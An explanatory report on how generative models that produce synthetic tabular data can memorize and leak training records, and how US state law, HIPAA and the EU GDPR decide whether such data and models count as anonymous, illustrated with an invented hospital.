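# Legal Anonymity and What Generative Models Memorize and Leak

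## Training data, generators and the legal line around personal data

Synthetic data is data that a computer model, called a generator, produces to imitate data collected from people. A hospital, bank or statistics office that may not freely share its records can train a generator on them and publish new rows drawn from the generator instead. Government projects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have used generators to release census data, as Ganev and De Cristofaro note in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), and companies sell synthetic data services to insurers, online retailers and hospitals.

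Privacy law gives them a further reason to do it. Data protection statutes cover personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Most of their provisions don't apply to data outside that class, which European law calls anonymous and American law calls de-identified. De-identified status usually comes with conditions for the holder. Many vendors and some recent American statutes place synthetic data outside the class because a model produced it. Security researchers attack generators and their output to measure what an outsider can learn about the people in the training records. A table can be legally anonymous even though an attacker can work out a patient's diagnosis from it. How often does the legal status of synthetic data fail to match its measured leakage?

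### How a generator produces a record

The training data is a table with one row per person and one column per attribute. The generator uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn random numbers into a new row. A training algorithm changes the weights until the generated rows show the same patterns as the training data, such as the spread of ages and the link between age and blood pressure. The weights then stay fixed, and whoever runs the model can sample from it by feeding in fresh random numbers for each new row. The number of rows is unlimited, so a model trained on ten thousand records can generate ten million.

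Generators produce synthetic rows in different ways. Synthpop, a statistical program, builds a row one column at a time, drawing each value based on those already drawn. MST counts how often values occur together in the real table, adds random noise to the counts and fits a model to the noisy counts. A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks in competition, one to produce rows and the other to distinguish them from real ones. Diffusion models such as TabDDPM start with pure noise and remove it in steps until a plausible row remains. Some developers fine-tune a large language model on the private records.

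None of these methods is designed to copy individual records, and a sampled row is not meant to reproduce any particular one. This is the main intuition behind the claim that synthetic data protects privacy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quoted by Ganev and De Cristofaro, backed that claim, holding that synthesis makes an attack "virtually impossible" because the original observations are no longer there.

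Generators are trained to produce data that resembles their training data. If a hospital has treated hundreds of similar patients, the generator can only reproduce their common pattern. But if it has treated only one patient of a given kind, that person's record is the best available description of such patients. In *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026) compare this with overfitting, in which a model follows its training data too closely to be useful on other data. They expect it where the data contains combinations of attributes that are rare in the population. The result is called memorization, which means that the model or its output depends on one particular record beyond what the model would have learned from the rest of the data.

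Not everything called synthetic carries this risk. Cofone and colleagues distinguish three types of synthetic data. Transformed data alters collected records while keeping chosen statistics, augmented data fills gaps in a collected dataset, and simulated data is based on background knowledge, such as the rules of a game or the laws of physics. A simulated game of Go contains no data about real people. Augmented data mostly describes hypothetical people, but a method that multiplies the few examples of a minority group can produce profiles close enough to the originals to identify the people in them. A single legal status for "synthetic" data would cover all three types despite their different risks.

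### An invented hospital

The running example is a made-up hospital with 20,000 patients. It picks 10,000 of them at random and trains a generator on their records, which hold age, sex, postcode, marital status, diagnoses, prescriptions, weight and test results. It publishes 10,000 synthetic rows for researchers to download. A year later it licenses the generator itself to a drug company. In the attack literature, the 10,000 patients in the training set are "members" and the other 10,000 are "non-members".

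One member is a 71-year-old man with type 2 diabetes, and the hospital has several hundred patients much like him. Another is a 34-year-old woman with an inherited metabolic disorder, the only patient in her postcode with that condition.

Their data can leak in three places. The most obvious is the training set, the real records on the hospital's own server, which a thief could steal or a careless employee could send to the wrong address. Nobody disputes that the law covers these records. Ganev and De Cristofaro stress that training on sensitive records is itself processing of personal data, so the hospital needs a lawful basis for the training run even if every row it publishes is anonymous. *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, a discussion of the European rules for sharing health data, points out that many people whose records are used to train generators may not have consented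 to that use, or to commercial use of the model afterwards.

The second place is the file of weights. Nobody can read a row directly from it, but the records shaped its numbers, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of any one record survives there. The last place is the output, starting with the published table.

An attacker with the published table has only one fixed draw, whereas the drug company can draw from the licensed model as often as it likes and can ask for particular kinds of row, such as women in their thirties from a given postcode. If an odd combination of diagnosis and prescriptions recurs far more often than chance would allow, that strongly suggests it came from a real person's record. Ganev and De Cristofaro write that between about 2018 and 2022 a vendor would typically produce a single synthetic dataset and discard the model. Newer products let customers query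 the generator, retrain it and draw unlimited datasets, but much of the legal and commercial argument about anonymity still concerns one dataset at a time. They argue that an assessment should start with the model, since it determines every table it could produce. For the hospital, that seems right from the day it signs the licence. Before then, if it has kept the model private, an outsider can attack only the table.

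### Attackers and what they know

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can only query the model or see its output, while one with white-box access also has the weights. A member of the public who downloads the hospital's table has the weakest form of black-box access, because they can't request more rows. The drug company has black-box access if the hospital lets it query the model over the internet, and white-box access if the hospital gives it the model's weights.

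The risk depends on what attackers already know as well as on what they can access. A neighbour of the woman with the metabolic disorder knows roughly how old she is and where she lives. Attributes like these, which an outsider can learn and use to pick a person out, are called quasi-identifiers. An attacker can find age, sex or postcode in public records, voter rolls or social media profiles. Deleting the names from a table therefore does little to make it anonymous, because the remaining attributes can identify people in combination. *SoK* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026), a systematic comparison of attacks on released tables, cites Latanya Sweeney's result that postcode, birth date and sex are enough to re-identify 87% of Americans, and an estimate by Rocher and colleagues that fifteen attributes would re-identify 99.98%. These figures measure how distinctive people are. They do not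 by themselves show that a synthetic table gives anyone away, since a row that matches the woman's age and postcode may not describe a real person.

A threat model states what the attacker can see, already knows and is trying to learn. Golob and colleagues give a clear example, in which the attacker sees the released table and one target's quasi-identifiers and tries to infer the target's remaining attributes. The attacker never sees the original data, the model's weights or anyone else's record. In the hospital example, this attacker is the neighbour who downloads the table. The threat model does not cover the drug company, which is a licensee, so a privacy claim that holds against the neighbour may fail against the company.

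Many privacy claims come with no threat model. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, examined papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 by three leading machine learning and language conferences. Papers often discussed synthetic data alongside privacy, but only a small minority of the ICML 2025 papers using synthetic data supported this with a formal guarantee or a test attack. The study applied automatic screening rules to the published texts, so it counts passing remarks as well as central claims. Almost every NeurIPS paper mentioned privacy, largely because the organisers require an ethics statement. The finding therefore concerns how papers argue for privacy, and Zhao and colleagues say that it does not show the data to be unsafe. Commercial documentation has the same gap. Vendors describe their output as "anonymous by construction", which explains how the rows were produced but not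 who might attack them or with what means.

### What the label does

If the hospital's table counts as anonymous, the hospital needs neither consent nor any other legal ground to share it. It also need not tell patients where the data went, give them a copy, delete anything at their request or check which country the file ends up in. Wrongly classifying the table as anonymous therefore removes all these duties at once. Cofone and colleagues find it paradoxical that transforming the data gives people some technical protection but may also take away their legal protection. In their view, whether this exchange is bad depends on the kind of synthetic data and the harm in question.

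Two recent decisions against IQVIA, a health data company, show how much depends on whether data is classified as anonymous. Both concerned real patient records and involved no generator. In September 2026 the Italian data protection authority ruled on a database covering about a million patients of 800 general practitioners, which IQVIA had called anonymous. The authority found that a persistent identifier tracked each patient over time and that, together with year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location, it made re-identification possible by reasonably available means. The data was therefore personal, and according to the European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, IQVIA had no appropriate legal basis, had not properly informed patients, had set no suitable retention periods and had carried out no impact assessment. The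 authority fined the company EUR 7 million and gave it 120 days to comply if it wanted to keep using the data.

The French authority, CNIL, had fined another company in the group €5 million in May 2026 over two data warehouses affecting tens of millions of people. IQVIA argued that the data was anonymous, so data protection rules did not apply. CNIL's *Health data* (2026) reports that the data was only pseudonymous, because a code had replaced each name but the person could still be identified. Before claiming the data was anonymous, the company had applied for CNIL's authorisation to process the same data as personal data.

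In research hospitals, the label usually takes effect through an ethics board. *First-Day Glycemic Exposure and 28-Day Mortality in the ICU* studied blood sugar and deaths in intensive care using records from 14 American institutions. Review boards waived ethics approval and patient consent for the study because the records were fully de-identified. Meeder and Doerr (2025), in *Our Theater of Anonymity*, criticise boards for judging risk only by whether data contains identifiers, when almost all data can be re-identified. Measurements on synthetic tables don't support a claim as strong as "almost all", but the criticism of relying on identifiers is sound without it. *Nature* reported in September 2025 (in an article listed in WashU Medicine's news) that, according to universities, AI-generated medical data can also sidestep the usual ethics review.

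The Czech national health information system has written this reasoning into its procedures. Researchers develop their analyses on a synthetic copy of the national database, and staff later run the finished analysis on the real one. According to *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*, results from the real database go through a technical and legal review, and staff suppress or merge any subgroup of fewer than ten people. Results from the synthetic copy need no such assessment because it contains only artificially generated records. Researchers must register before they can use it, which limits the exposure. But the exemption depends entirely on where the records came from, so this procedure would not catch a rare patient whose record the generator had reproduced.

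### Two questions

An attacker who knows the male patient's age, sex and postcode sees that most such men in the hospital's table have diabetes and guesses that he does too. The guess is right, but it would have been just as right if the hospital had left his record out of the training set, because the generator learned the same pattern from several hundred other men's records. The female patient's case may be different. If a row with her disorder appears in the table only because her record was in the training set, the table has disclosed something about her that the other records could not have supplied.

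Two questions therefore run through everything that follows. Does the output depend on a particular person's record? And does the legal test ask that?

Experimenters can test how much a generator reveals about the people in its training data by running the same attack on them (members) and on people outside the data (non-members). Golob and colleagues did this with 1,000 census records, giving the attacker every attribute except whether a person's income was high or low. On their scale, random guessing scores 50 and perfect guessing scores 100. For non-members, the attacks did about equally well against two of the most faithful generators, scoring 72.1 for Synthpop and 72.9 for TabDDPM. For members, the score rose only to 73.7 for Synthpop but to 86.4 for TabDDPM, so TabDDPM leaked much more information specific to the people in its training data.

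Three of the thirteen release methods in that comparison showed a gap too large to be explained by chance: TabDDPM and two older de-identification techniques that edit real records instead of generating new ones. This gives a rough first answer to how often a method's label fails to match what it leaks. It is rough because it comes from a single attribute in a small dataset, and an average near zero can hide one badly exposed person. It also doesn't cover the man with diabetes, whose condition is revealed whether or not the table depends on his record.

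The second question is harder because legal tests depend on other things. In American statutes, these are mainly whether someone could link the data to a person and what the holder has promised. In Europe, they are the means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use. Tables from Synthpop and TabDDPM would both closely imitate the hospital's records without containing names, so a lawyer who had only the tables would have little reason to treat them differently.

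## De-identified data in US law and the place of synthetic data

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so the law that covers a person's data depends on who holds the data. The federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs patient records at hospitals, clinics and health insurers, and at the contractors who handle records for them. State consumer privacy acts, where they exist, cover most other companies. The invented hospital's table starts out under HIPAA and may fall under state law once the drug company has it.

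### The state test

Most state privacy acts define de-identified data by three conditions, following a 2012 report by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency. The data must not be reasonably linkable to a person, the holder must have publicly promised to keep it de-identified and not to re-identify anyone, and the holder must have bound every recipient to the same terms by contract. Most acts also call for the holder to take reasonable measures against re-identification.

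Because the promise and the contracts are made by a company, the same table can be de-identified on one company's server and personal data on the server of a rival that has promised nothing. This fits the point that risk depends on the attacker. A contract gives the drug company a good reason not to try to re-identify anyone, but it doesn't restrain a neighbour who downloads the table, unless the hospital's website makes every visitor accept terms first.

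States define de-identified data differently. Under the Utah Code's *Definitions* (2026), the data must not be reasonably linkable to an individual whom someone could "readily" identify. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), which restates the definitions in the state's Consumer Privacy Act, also excludes data that someone could reasonably use to "infer information about" a particular consumer.

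No row in the hospital's table is linkable to the 71-year-old man with diabetes, so he has no complaint under Utah's wording. But his neighbour can still use the table to infer his illness, and on a literal reading of California's wording that would be enough to make the table personal information. That reading probably goes too far, because every useful health statistic supports an inference about somebody, and the word "reasonably" allows a court to avoid banning them all. Neither state's wording separates what the table reveals because his record was in the training set from what it would have revealed without his record.

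California also lets a business try to re-identify its own data solely to check that its de-identification works. Utah's definition has no such exception and requires the holder to promise not to attempt re-identification. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a Utah company against running the attacks that researchers use to measure leakage, though it's hard to imagine a regulator punishing a company for testing itself.

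### HIPAA's two routes

The HIPAA Privacy Rule gives a hospital two ways to de-identify patient records. The simpler one, Safe Harbor, requires the hospital to remove eighteen kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The hospital must remove any location smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It may keep only the year of a birth or admission date, and it must put everyone over 89 into a single age group. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

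This list makes ZIP code and birth date less precise, two of the three attributes behind Latanya Sweeney's result, but it doesn't restrict diagnoses, prescriptions, test results or marital status. If the hospital shortens its ZIP codes, the table passes with every rare diagnosis still in it, including any row that copies the 34-year-old woman with the inherited metabolic disorder. Her real record would pass too. The condition about actual knowledge might stop the hospital if its staff realise that she is the only such patient in the area. Perversely, a hospital can avoid acquiring that knowledge by never looking for unique patients.

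A hospital might argue that it can skip the HIPAA Safe Harbor checklist for synthetic data because a sampled ZIP code doesn't belong to any patient. The Privacy Rule, which dates from 2000, has no provision for generated records. The argument holds only to the extent that the generator hasn't copied any patient's data, and dropping the ZIP code column is easier than proving that.

The other route is Expert Determination. A person with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the supporting methods and results. The rule sets no number for "very small". The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. This makes the route a natural model for audits of synthetic data, because the expert has to consider who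 will attack and what they will use. An expert who approves the table for public download has considered the neighbour, but that opinion doesn't cover the drug company, which will hold the generator itself. It also doesn't cover the man with diabetes, because the neighbour who guesses his illness has not identified any patient in the data.

HIPAA does not require a public promise or, in general, a contract with recipients. Once data meets either de-identification standard, the Privacy Rule no longer applies to it, whoever holds it. The rule also lets a hospital use patient records to create de-identified data without asking the patients. It therefore permits the training run, provided that the output really is de-identified, whereas European law requires a separate legal basis for training.

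### What Utah enacted

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), better known as S.B. 149, added an express rule on synthetic data to the definitions in the Utah Consumer Privacy Act, effective 1 May 2024. The same bill separately created the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, with an AI office and a programme for testing new products under relaxed rules.

Legislators added a sentence there providing that de-identified data "includes synthetic data", and defined synthetic data as data "generated by computer algorithms or statistical models" that also "does not contain personal data". The existing definition of personal data covers information linked, or reasonably linkable, to an identified or identifiable individual, but excludes de-identified data. It therefore also excludes synthetic data that meets the new definition.

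The synthetic data rule is in Chapter 61 and has no expiry date, whereas the AI Policy Act, now Chapter 72, is temporary. The 2024 bill scheduled the Act's repeal for May 2025. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) postponed the repeal, and the Utah Code's *Repeal dates* (2025) now sets it for 1 July 2027.

S.B. 149 also introduced a citation error. The contract clause required recipients to take reasonable measures and make the public promise, and it identified those two duties by subsection number. The drafters put the new sentence on synthetic data where the duties had been and renumbered the duties, but didn't update the citation. For two years the clause therefore cited paragraphs that didn't exist. A court would very likely have read it as referring to the renumbered duties, so the error probably didn't change anyone's obligations. The Utah Code has carried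 a corrected citation since 6 May 2026.

The contract clause will change again on 1 January 2027. The Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Motor Vehicle Data Privacy* (2026) extends it to everything in the main definition of de-identified data. That includes the clause itself, so recipients will apparently have to bind their own recipients by contract. Legislators have now revised this definition twice in one year without changing the wording on synthetic data.

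Utah's act does not cover the hospital. The Utah Code's *General Provisions* (2023) exempt health care providers subject to HIPAA and their contractors, along with universities, nonprofits and government bodies. The act also covers only companies with annual revenue of at least $25 million that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers, or at least 25,000 if they earn most of their revenue by selling data. Utah's rule therefore matters most to businesses such as diet apps, online retailers and data brokers.

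It could matter to the drug company as well. The act exempts data derived from patient records if someone has de-identified it to the HIPAA standard. If the hospital used Safe Harbor or hired an expert, the company can rely on that work. But if the hospital did neither because it assumed that synthetic records didn't belong to any real person, the company may have to defend the table under Utah's own definition.

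### Does generation itself confer the status?

Vendors would like Utah's rule to mean that data is de-identified because a model produced it. The argument for that reading has the following steps.

Premise 1: Personal data excludes de-identified data.

Premise 2: De-identified data includes synthetic data.

Premise 3: Synthetic data is data that an algorithm or model generated and that contains no personal data.

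Premise 4: A row sampled from a generator describes nobody, so it contains no personal data.

Conclusion: The table is de-identified because a generator produced it, and its holder has nothing further to show.

The rival argument starts from the same definition of synthetic data.

Premise 1: Synthetic data is data that an algorithm or model generated and that contains no personal data.

Premise 2: Personal data is information reasonably linkable to an identifiable individual.

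Premise 3: A generated row can be reasonably linkable to a real person, for instance when the generator has reproduced a rare patient's record.

A table that contains a row linkable to a person is not synthetic data in the legal sense. Deciding whether a table qualifies therefore requires first settling whether any of its rows can be linked to someone.

The two arguments differ on whether sampled rows ever describe a real person. The claim that they never do is hard to defend in general, because some generators leak much more about people in their training data than about people outside it.

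The breadth of Utah's wording also counts against the vendors. Almost everything a computer produces is "generated by computer algorithms", including the output of a payroll program or of a script that copies patient records and gives each one a new number. If generation were enough, all of that output would be synthetic data. The requirement that the data contain no personal data therefore has to separate synthetic data from other output, and it can't do that if everything a model produces meets it automatically.

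Vendors can fairly ask why the legislature mentioned synthetic data if a generated table must pass the linkability test anyway. One answer is that the sentence exempts the holder from the other duties, so a company whose generated rows really are unlinkable could publish them without a public promise or contracts. On a stricter reading, "includes" merely gives an example and every duty still applies. The sentence would then change very little, and courts are usually reluctant to read a statute that way.

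The definitions are also circular. Suppose someone could reasonably link a row to the woman with the metabolic disorder. If the row is assumed not to be personal data, then the table is synthetic and therefore de-identified, so the row is not personal data. If the row is assumed to be personal data, then the table is not synthetic, the exclusion doesn't apply, and the row is personal data because it is linkable to her. Both assumptions are consistent with the definitions. Starting with the legislature's positive criterion for personal data, a link to an individual, avoids the circularity. On that approach, her row is personal data, and generation alone doesn't change its status.

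This seems the better reading, but a court may take years to settle the question because only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

### The case for a bright line

Whatever the legislature meant, a state might adopt the simple rule that vendors want because it offers certainty. A company would know the legal status of its table before spending anything on experts or contract negotiations, and a small laboratory could obtain data that only large ones can now afford. A September 2025 editorial in *Nature* reported proponents' view that synthetic data can move more freely because it carries less risk of identifying study participants. Its example was AI models that use synthetic data to help interpret X-rays amid a worldwide shortage of radiologists. *Synthetic Health Data* (Susser, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) adds that generated records might fill gaps in data on rare conditions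 and small patient groups.

A rule that pushed data holders towards synthetic data generators could reduce leakage on average, which is a better argument for it than convenience. Holders who find synthetic data legally awkward may release edited real records instead, and those can leak more. Two of the three methods that clearly leaked in the comparison by Golob and colleagues were older techniques that edit real records.

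But the rule would give the same status to a generator that leaks almost nothing about the people in its training data and to one that leaks a great deal. It would also discourage companies from testing for leaks and adding noise. Testing costs money and noise makes the data less faithful, yet a company that did both would have no legal advantage over one that did neither. Patients with rare conditions would fare worst, since researchers most want to generate more data like theirs and generators are most likely to copy their records.

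Safe Harbor shows that a clear legal rule can be based on a file's contents. Anyone can check a table for ZIP codes, but nobody can tell from a synthetic table alone whether the generator memorized a patient. A legislature that wanted certainty could automatically treat simulated data as de-identified, because it is produced without personal records. This rule would be narrow, but it would classify everything it covered correctly.

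### California and the model itself

California's Assembly Bill 1008 addresses the model instead of its output. It became law on 28 September 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1008* (2024), and took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the *California Legislative Session Roundup* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. The bill provides that personal information can exist in many formats, including paper, video tapes and "abstract digital formats". These digital formats include compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

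An earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, named "the model weights of artificial neural networks" instead. The change moved the emphasis from the file to what the system can produce. A file of weights is easy to identify, but whether a system is capable of producing someone's personal information depends on how hard people try to make it do so, and the bill has no standard for how much effort counts.

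Industry groups asked for a veto in a letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association. CCIA (2024) called the clause "inaccurate and misleading" and complained that the bill did not define "AI systems". FPF (2024), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, was less hostile. It identified ambiguities that would need regulatory guidance, noted that European regulators were still working on whether language models store personal data, and urged California's enforcers to talk to their counterparts abroad.

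The clause can be read narrowly or broadly. Read narrowly, it adds AI systems to the places where personal information may be found, but the information must still identify or relate to a particular consumer. Read broadly, it makes a system that can output a person's details personal information in itself, so that person's deletion request could extend to the model's weights. The phrase "can exist in" favours the narrow reading, because it describes AI systems as places where information is held. But a system's ability to output personal information is weak evidence that it contains any. A language model trained without a woman's address can still output it if a user types it into the prompt.

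California's clause fits the hospital's generator rather well. If the drug company's queries keep returning the same rare disorder with the same prescriptions, the system can very probably output one patient's information, even if the hospital's published table has no such row. The clause gives the company a reason to examine the model's weights. HIPAA's checklist and Utah's definition give it little reason to, because the checklist was written for records and the definition depends on the data a model generates.

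The California bill contains no rule for synthetic data. A generated table must meet the ordinary definition of de-identified information, including the part about inference, and its holder must make the public promise and bind recipients. A company that works in both states could have a table that counts as de-identified in Utah without further steps but needs all of them in California. The hospital would again be mostly exempt, because California's act covers organisations run for profit and separately exempts patient information that HIPAA already governs.

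### Research ethics boards

An ethics board normally considers how a study affects participants' rights, safety, dignity and well-being. Nature has reported that some institutions waive this review for research using synthetic data, but its reporting does not establish how common the waivers are. In 2021, Washington University's medical school promoted synthetic data to its researchers under a headline that described it as coming "without patient-privacy concerns".

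The waiver has some basis in American research rules, which protect people whose identifiable private information an investigator obtains. Information counts as identifiable if the investigator could readily work out whose it is. A researcher who downloads the hospital's table to study blood sugar probably couldn't, so the board may be right that the study has no human subjects. But the board is judging only that investigator, and anyone can download the table.

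Whoever trains the generator does handle identifiable records, and a review at that point could address questions that no later board will consider: whether the model copied rare patients, who will receive the table, and whether the hospital may sell access to the model. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have urged policy-makers to set rules for synthetic data in medical research, in an article subtitled "the time is now". For the hypothetical hospital, a sensible rule would require one review before training and another a year later, when the drug company asks for the model's weights.

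## The European test for anonymous data and anonymous AI models

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, uses a single standard for anonymity, with no checklist like Safe Harbor and no special rule for synthetic data. If the invented hospital were in Europe, that standard would settle the status of both its table and its generator. It comes from Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the regulation's articles. Under the recital, whether a person is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, either by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or by outsiders.

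National regulators agree on common interpretations of the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) covers AI models, and its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) cover data in general. The guidelines are a draft that the regulators adopted in July 2026 and opened to public comment until 30 October, so the final version may differ. Neither document binds a court, but the regulators who wrote them would also conduct any investigation of the hospital.

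### Who could identify a patient, and how

Identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. The EDPB gives the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. The woman with the metabolic disorder is similarly identifiable because she is the hospital's only such patient in her postcode.

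The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted that a means of identification doesn't count if nobody could carry it out, if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law forbids it. The EDPB leaves limited room for these arguments. It notes that most documented re-identification techniques run on ordinary hardware and that AI agents will probably make them cheaper, so effort is mainly an obstacle when the attacker also needs information that is hard to find. A company without the skills can hire someone who has them. The EDPB also warns against arguing that nobody would bother, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident. Its list of possible attackers ranges from neighbours and colleagues to cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies.

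The EDPB takes legal bans into account because it assumes that people obey the law unless there is concrete evidence that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches. It doesn't extend this assumption to contracts. A clause against re-identification can supplement technical measures, but the parties can revise or ignore it. American state acts, by comparison, make a public promise and binding contracts part of the definition of de-identified data. A European hospital could put any promise into the drug company's licence, but it would still have to examine what the company could find out.

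### The same data in different hands

In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice considered data passed from one organisation to another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The SRB had not told the commenters about Deloitte, and argued that it didn't need to because the comments were anonymous to Deloitte.

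The Court accepted the general idea behind this argument, that data can be personal for an organisation that can identify people from it and anonymous for one that has no reasonable means of doing so. But the SRB lost on its duty to inform people. As the EDPB summarises the ruling, that duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and the SRB knew who everyone was then. It therefore had to name Deloitte as the recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

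Lawyers call this the relative approach. As under the American rule, the same table can have a different legal status at two companies, but in Europe the status depends on what each holder can find out. The EDPB adds limits that stop organisations from using the approach to escape the law. An agency that analyses a retailer's customer file on the retailer's instructions holds personal data if the retailer can identify the customers, even if the agency can't. For an independent research institute that receives patient records without names, the test is whether the institute itself can identify the patients. But if the institute is reasonably likely to pass the records to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the records are personal data for that transfer, and indirectly for the institute too.

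Publication removes most of the benefit of the relative approach. In *OC v Commission*, an earlier case about a press release, the Court considered whether investigative journalists could identify the person, because press releases are meant for journalists and some of them are skilled researchers. The hospital's table is meant for anyone who wants to download it, including the woman's neighbour. The generator would go only to the drug company, so the hospital could limit its assessment to a smaller group of people, provided the company is unlikely to pass it on.

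### When a model is anonymous

Irish regulators asked the EDPB in September 2024 whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no and said that regulators have to decide case by case. Some models can never be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic that person's voice. In other models, information from the training records may remain "absorbed" in the weights, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original but still allows someone to recover it. Lawyers and regulators dispute whether weights can themselves be personal data, which a later section discusses.

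The EDPB sets two conditions for an anonymous model, and both must hold for every person in the training set. The likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods, must be insignificant. The likelihood that anyone would obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Both conditions take into account all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB does not put a number on "insignificant".

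A model can meet one condition but not the other. Suppose the hospital adds a filter that blocks any generated row matching a real patient. Someone who only sends queries would learn less, but the filter doesn't change the weights, and the drug company could switch it off once it had the files. The EDPB recognises that such measures may lower the risk from queries without affecting direct extraction, and it tells regulators to consider direct access as well. Slight errors in a generated record don't help the hospital either, because the EDPB counts inaccurate personal data that someone infers statistically from a model.

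Access also affects how much testing a regulator should expect. The EDPB distinguishes a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods, from an internal one that only employees can use. During the year the hospital keeps its generator private, it could therefore defend a claim of anonymity with less evidence than it would need after licensing the weights. It would still have to account for the risk of theft or accidental disclosure.

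The hospital has to provide evidence that its model is anonymous. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the hospital took effective measures to anonymize the model, it may conclude that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, without having to show that the model leaked any patient's data. The EDPB adds that withstanding well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

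If a controller trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of running the model. A drug company could thus use the generator even if the hospital had no right to train it, although the hospital could still face a penalty for the training.

### Isolation, linkage and inference

The 2026 guidelines update a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. The Working Party had asked whether someone could single out a person, link records or infer information, and the EDPB has recast these questions as three criteria.

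A dataset meets No Record Isolation if it contains no unique combination of attribute values that relates to one individual. The more attributes a record has, the more likely it is to be unique. If the hospital published its real records without names, the dataset would fail this criterion because few patients share the same age, postcode, prescriptions and test results. Nearly all the synthetic rows would be unique too, but a unique row isolates someone only if it relates to a real person. The criterion therefore does little to separate good synthetic tables from bad ones until someone has worked out which rows, if any, describe a real patient.

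The "No Linkage" criterion concerns matching records with other information about the same person. In the EDPB's running example, a research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses with their sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone with another dataset containing the same attributes could try to match the two. The regulators warn that adding noise may not prevent this, because robust attacks tolerate errors. A dataset is likely to pass if its information is not recorded elsewhere and doesn't correlate with anything that is. The examples they suggest are answers to an opinion survey without demographic questions, or bodily states that vary over time and that many patients share.

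No Inference is the most important of the three for synthetic data. The EDPB explains that inference can work on data that represents correlations in the original records rather than the records themselves, and it gives AI models and synthetic data as examples. An attacker queries or prompts them with known facts about a person and tries to elicit new ones. The neighbour does this by filtering the hospital's table for women aged 34 in one postcode.

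The controller can apply the criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it asks whether an attack could work for anybody, without distinguishing between possible attackers. Under the contextual approach, it asks who could actually get hold of the data and what else those people know. The simplified approach may lead a hospital to treat anonymous data as personal, while the contextual approach may lead it to treat personal data as anonymous because it overlooked a possible attacker. The EDPB stresses that the simplified approach isn't a stricter legal standard, so failing it doesn't prove that the hospital broke the law.

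A dataset that meets all three criteria under either approach is anonymous. One that fails a criterion may still be anonymous, so the controller has to look further. If someone can link the research institute's table to another dataset, the controller checks whether the combined information identifies anybody, as it would if the other dataset contained names. If it doesn't identify anyone directly, the controller tests it against the three criteria again. If someone can isolate a record, the controller checks whether that record allows someone to single out the person, possibly with the help of linked data.

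After that, the controller can still rely on context. The research institute keeps its table under strong security and lists who might still get it: authorised staff, accidental recipients, hackers, public authorities and anyone they might pass it to. It reasons that none of them would know that a particular patient is in the table, and that friends and relatives, who might know, are extremely unlikely to receive it. The hospital can't make this argument about a table that anyone can download.

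### John Smith's record

The EDPB does not treat every guess about a person as a violation, and counts only inferences that are both specific and meaningful. An inference is specific if it reveals something about one particular person, whom someone has identified or could identify. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the released data, and be impossible to obtain from general knowledge or data about the wider population.

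One of the EDPB's examples is a bank whose anonymised loan records show that people with a certain combination of attributes tend not to repay. When a new applicant has those attributes, the bank infers that lending to this person is risky. The inference is about an identified person and could lead the bank to refuse the loan. But the applicant was never in the records, so the records don't relate to the applicant and can still meet the criterion.

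The harder case is a person who was in the original data. The EDPB says the best way to settle it is to trace how the attacker reached the conclusion. If the model is too opaque for that, the controller can run a comparison, which the EDPB formalises in a footnote.

Let D be the original dataset, which includes data about a man named John Smith, and let A be the anonymisation process, so the released data is A(D). Let D′ be D without John Smith's data. An attacker wants to infer some property S of his, such as an illness. If the attacker can infer S from A(D) but not from A(D′), the inference relies on his record, and the released data relates to him. If the inference works in the same way from both, it comes from what the other records show about people like him, because D′ doesn't contain his record.

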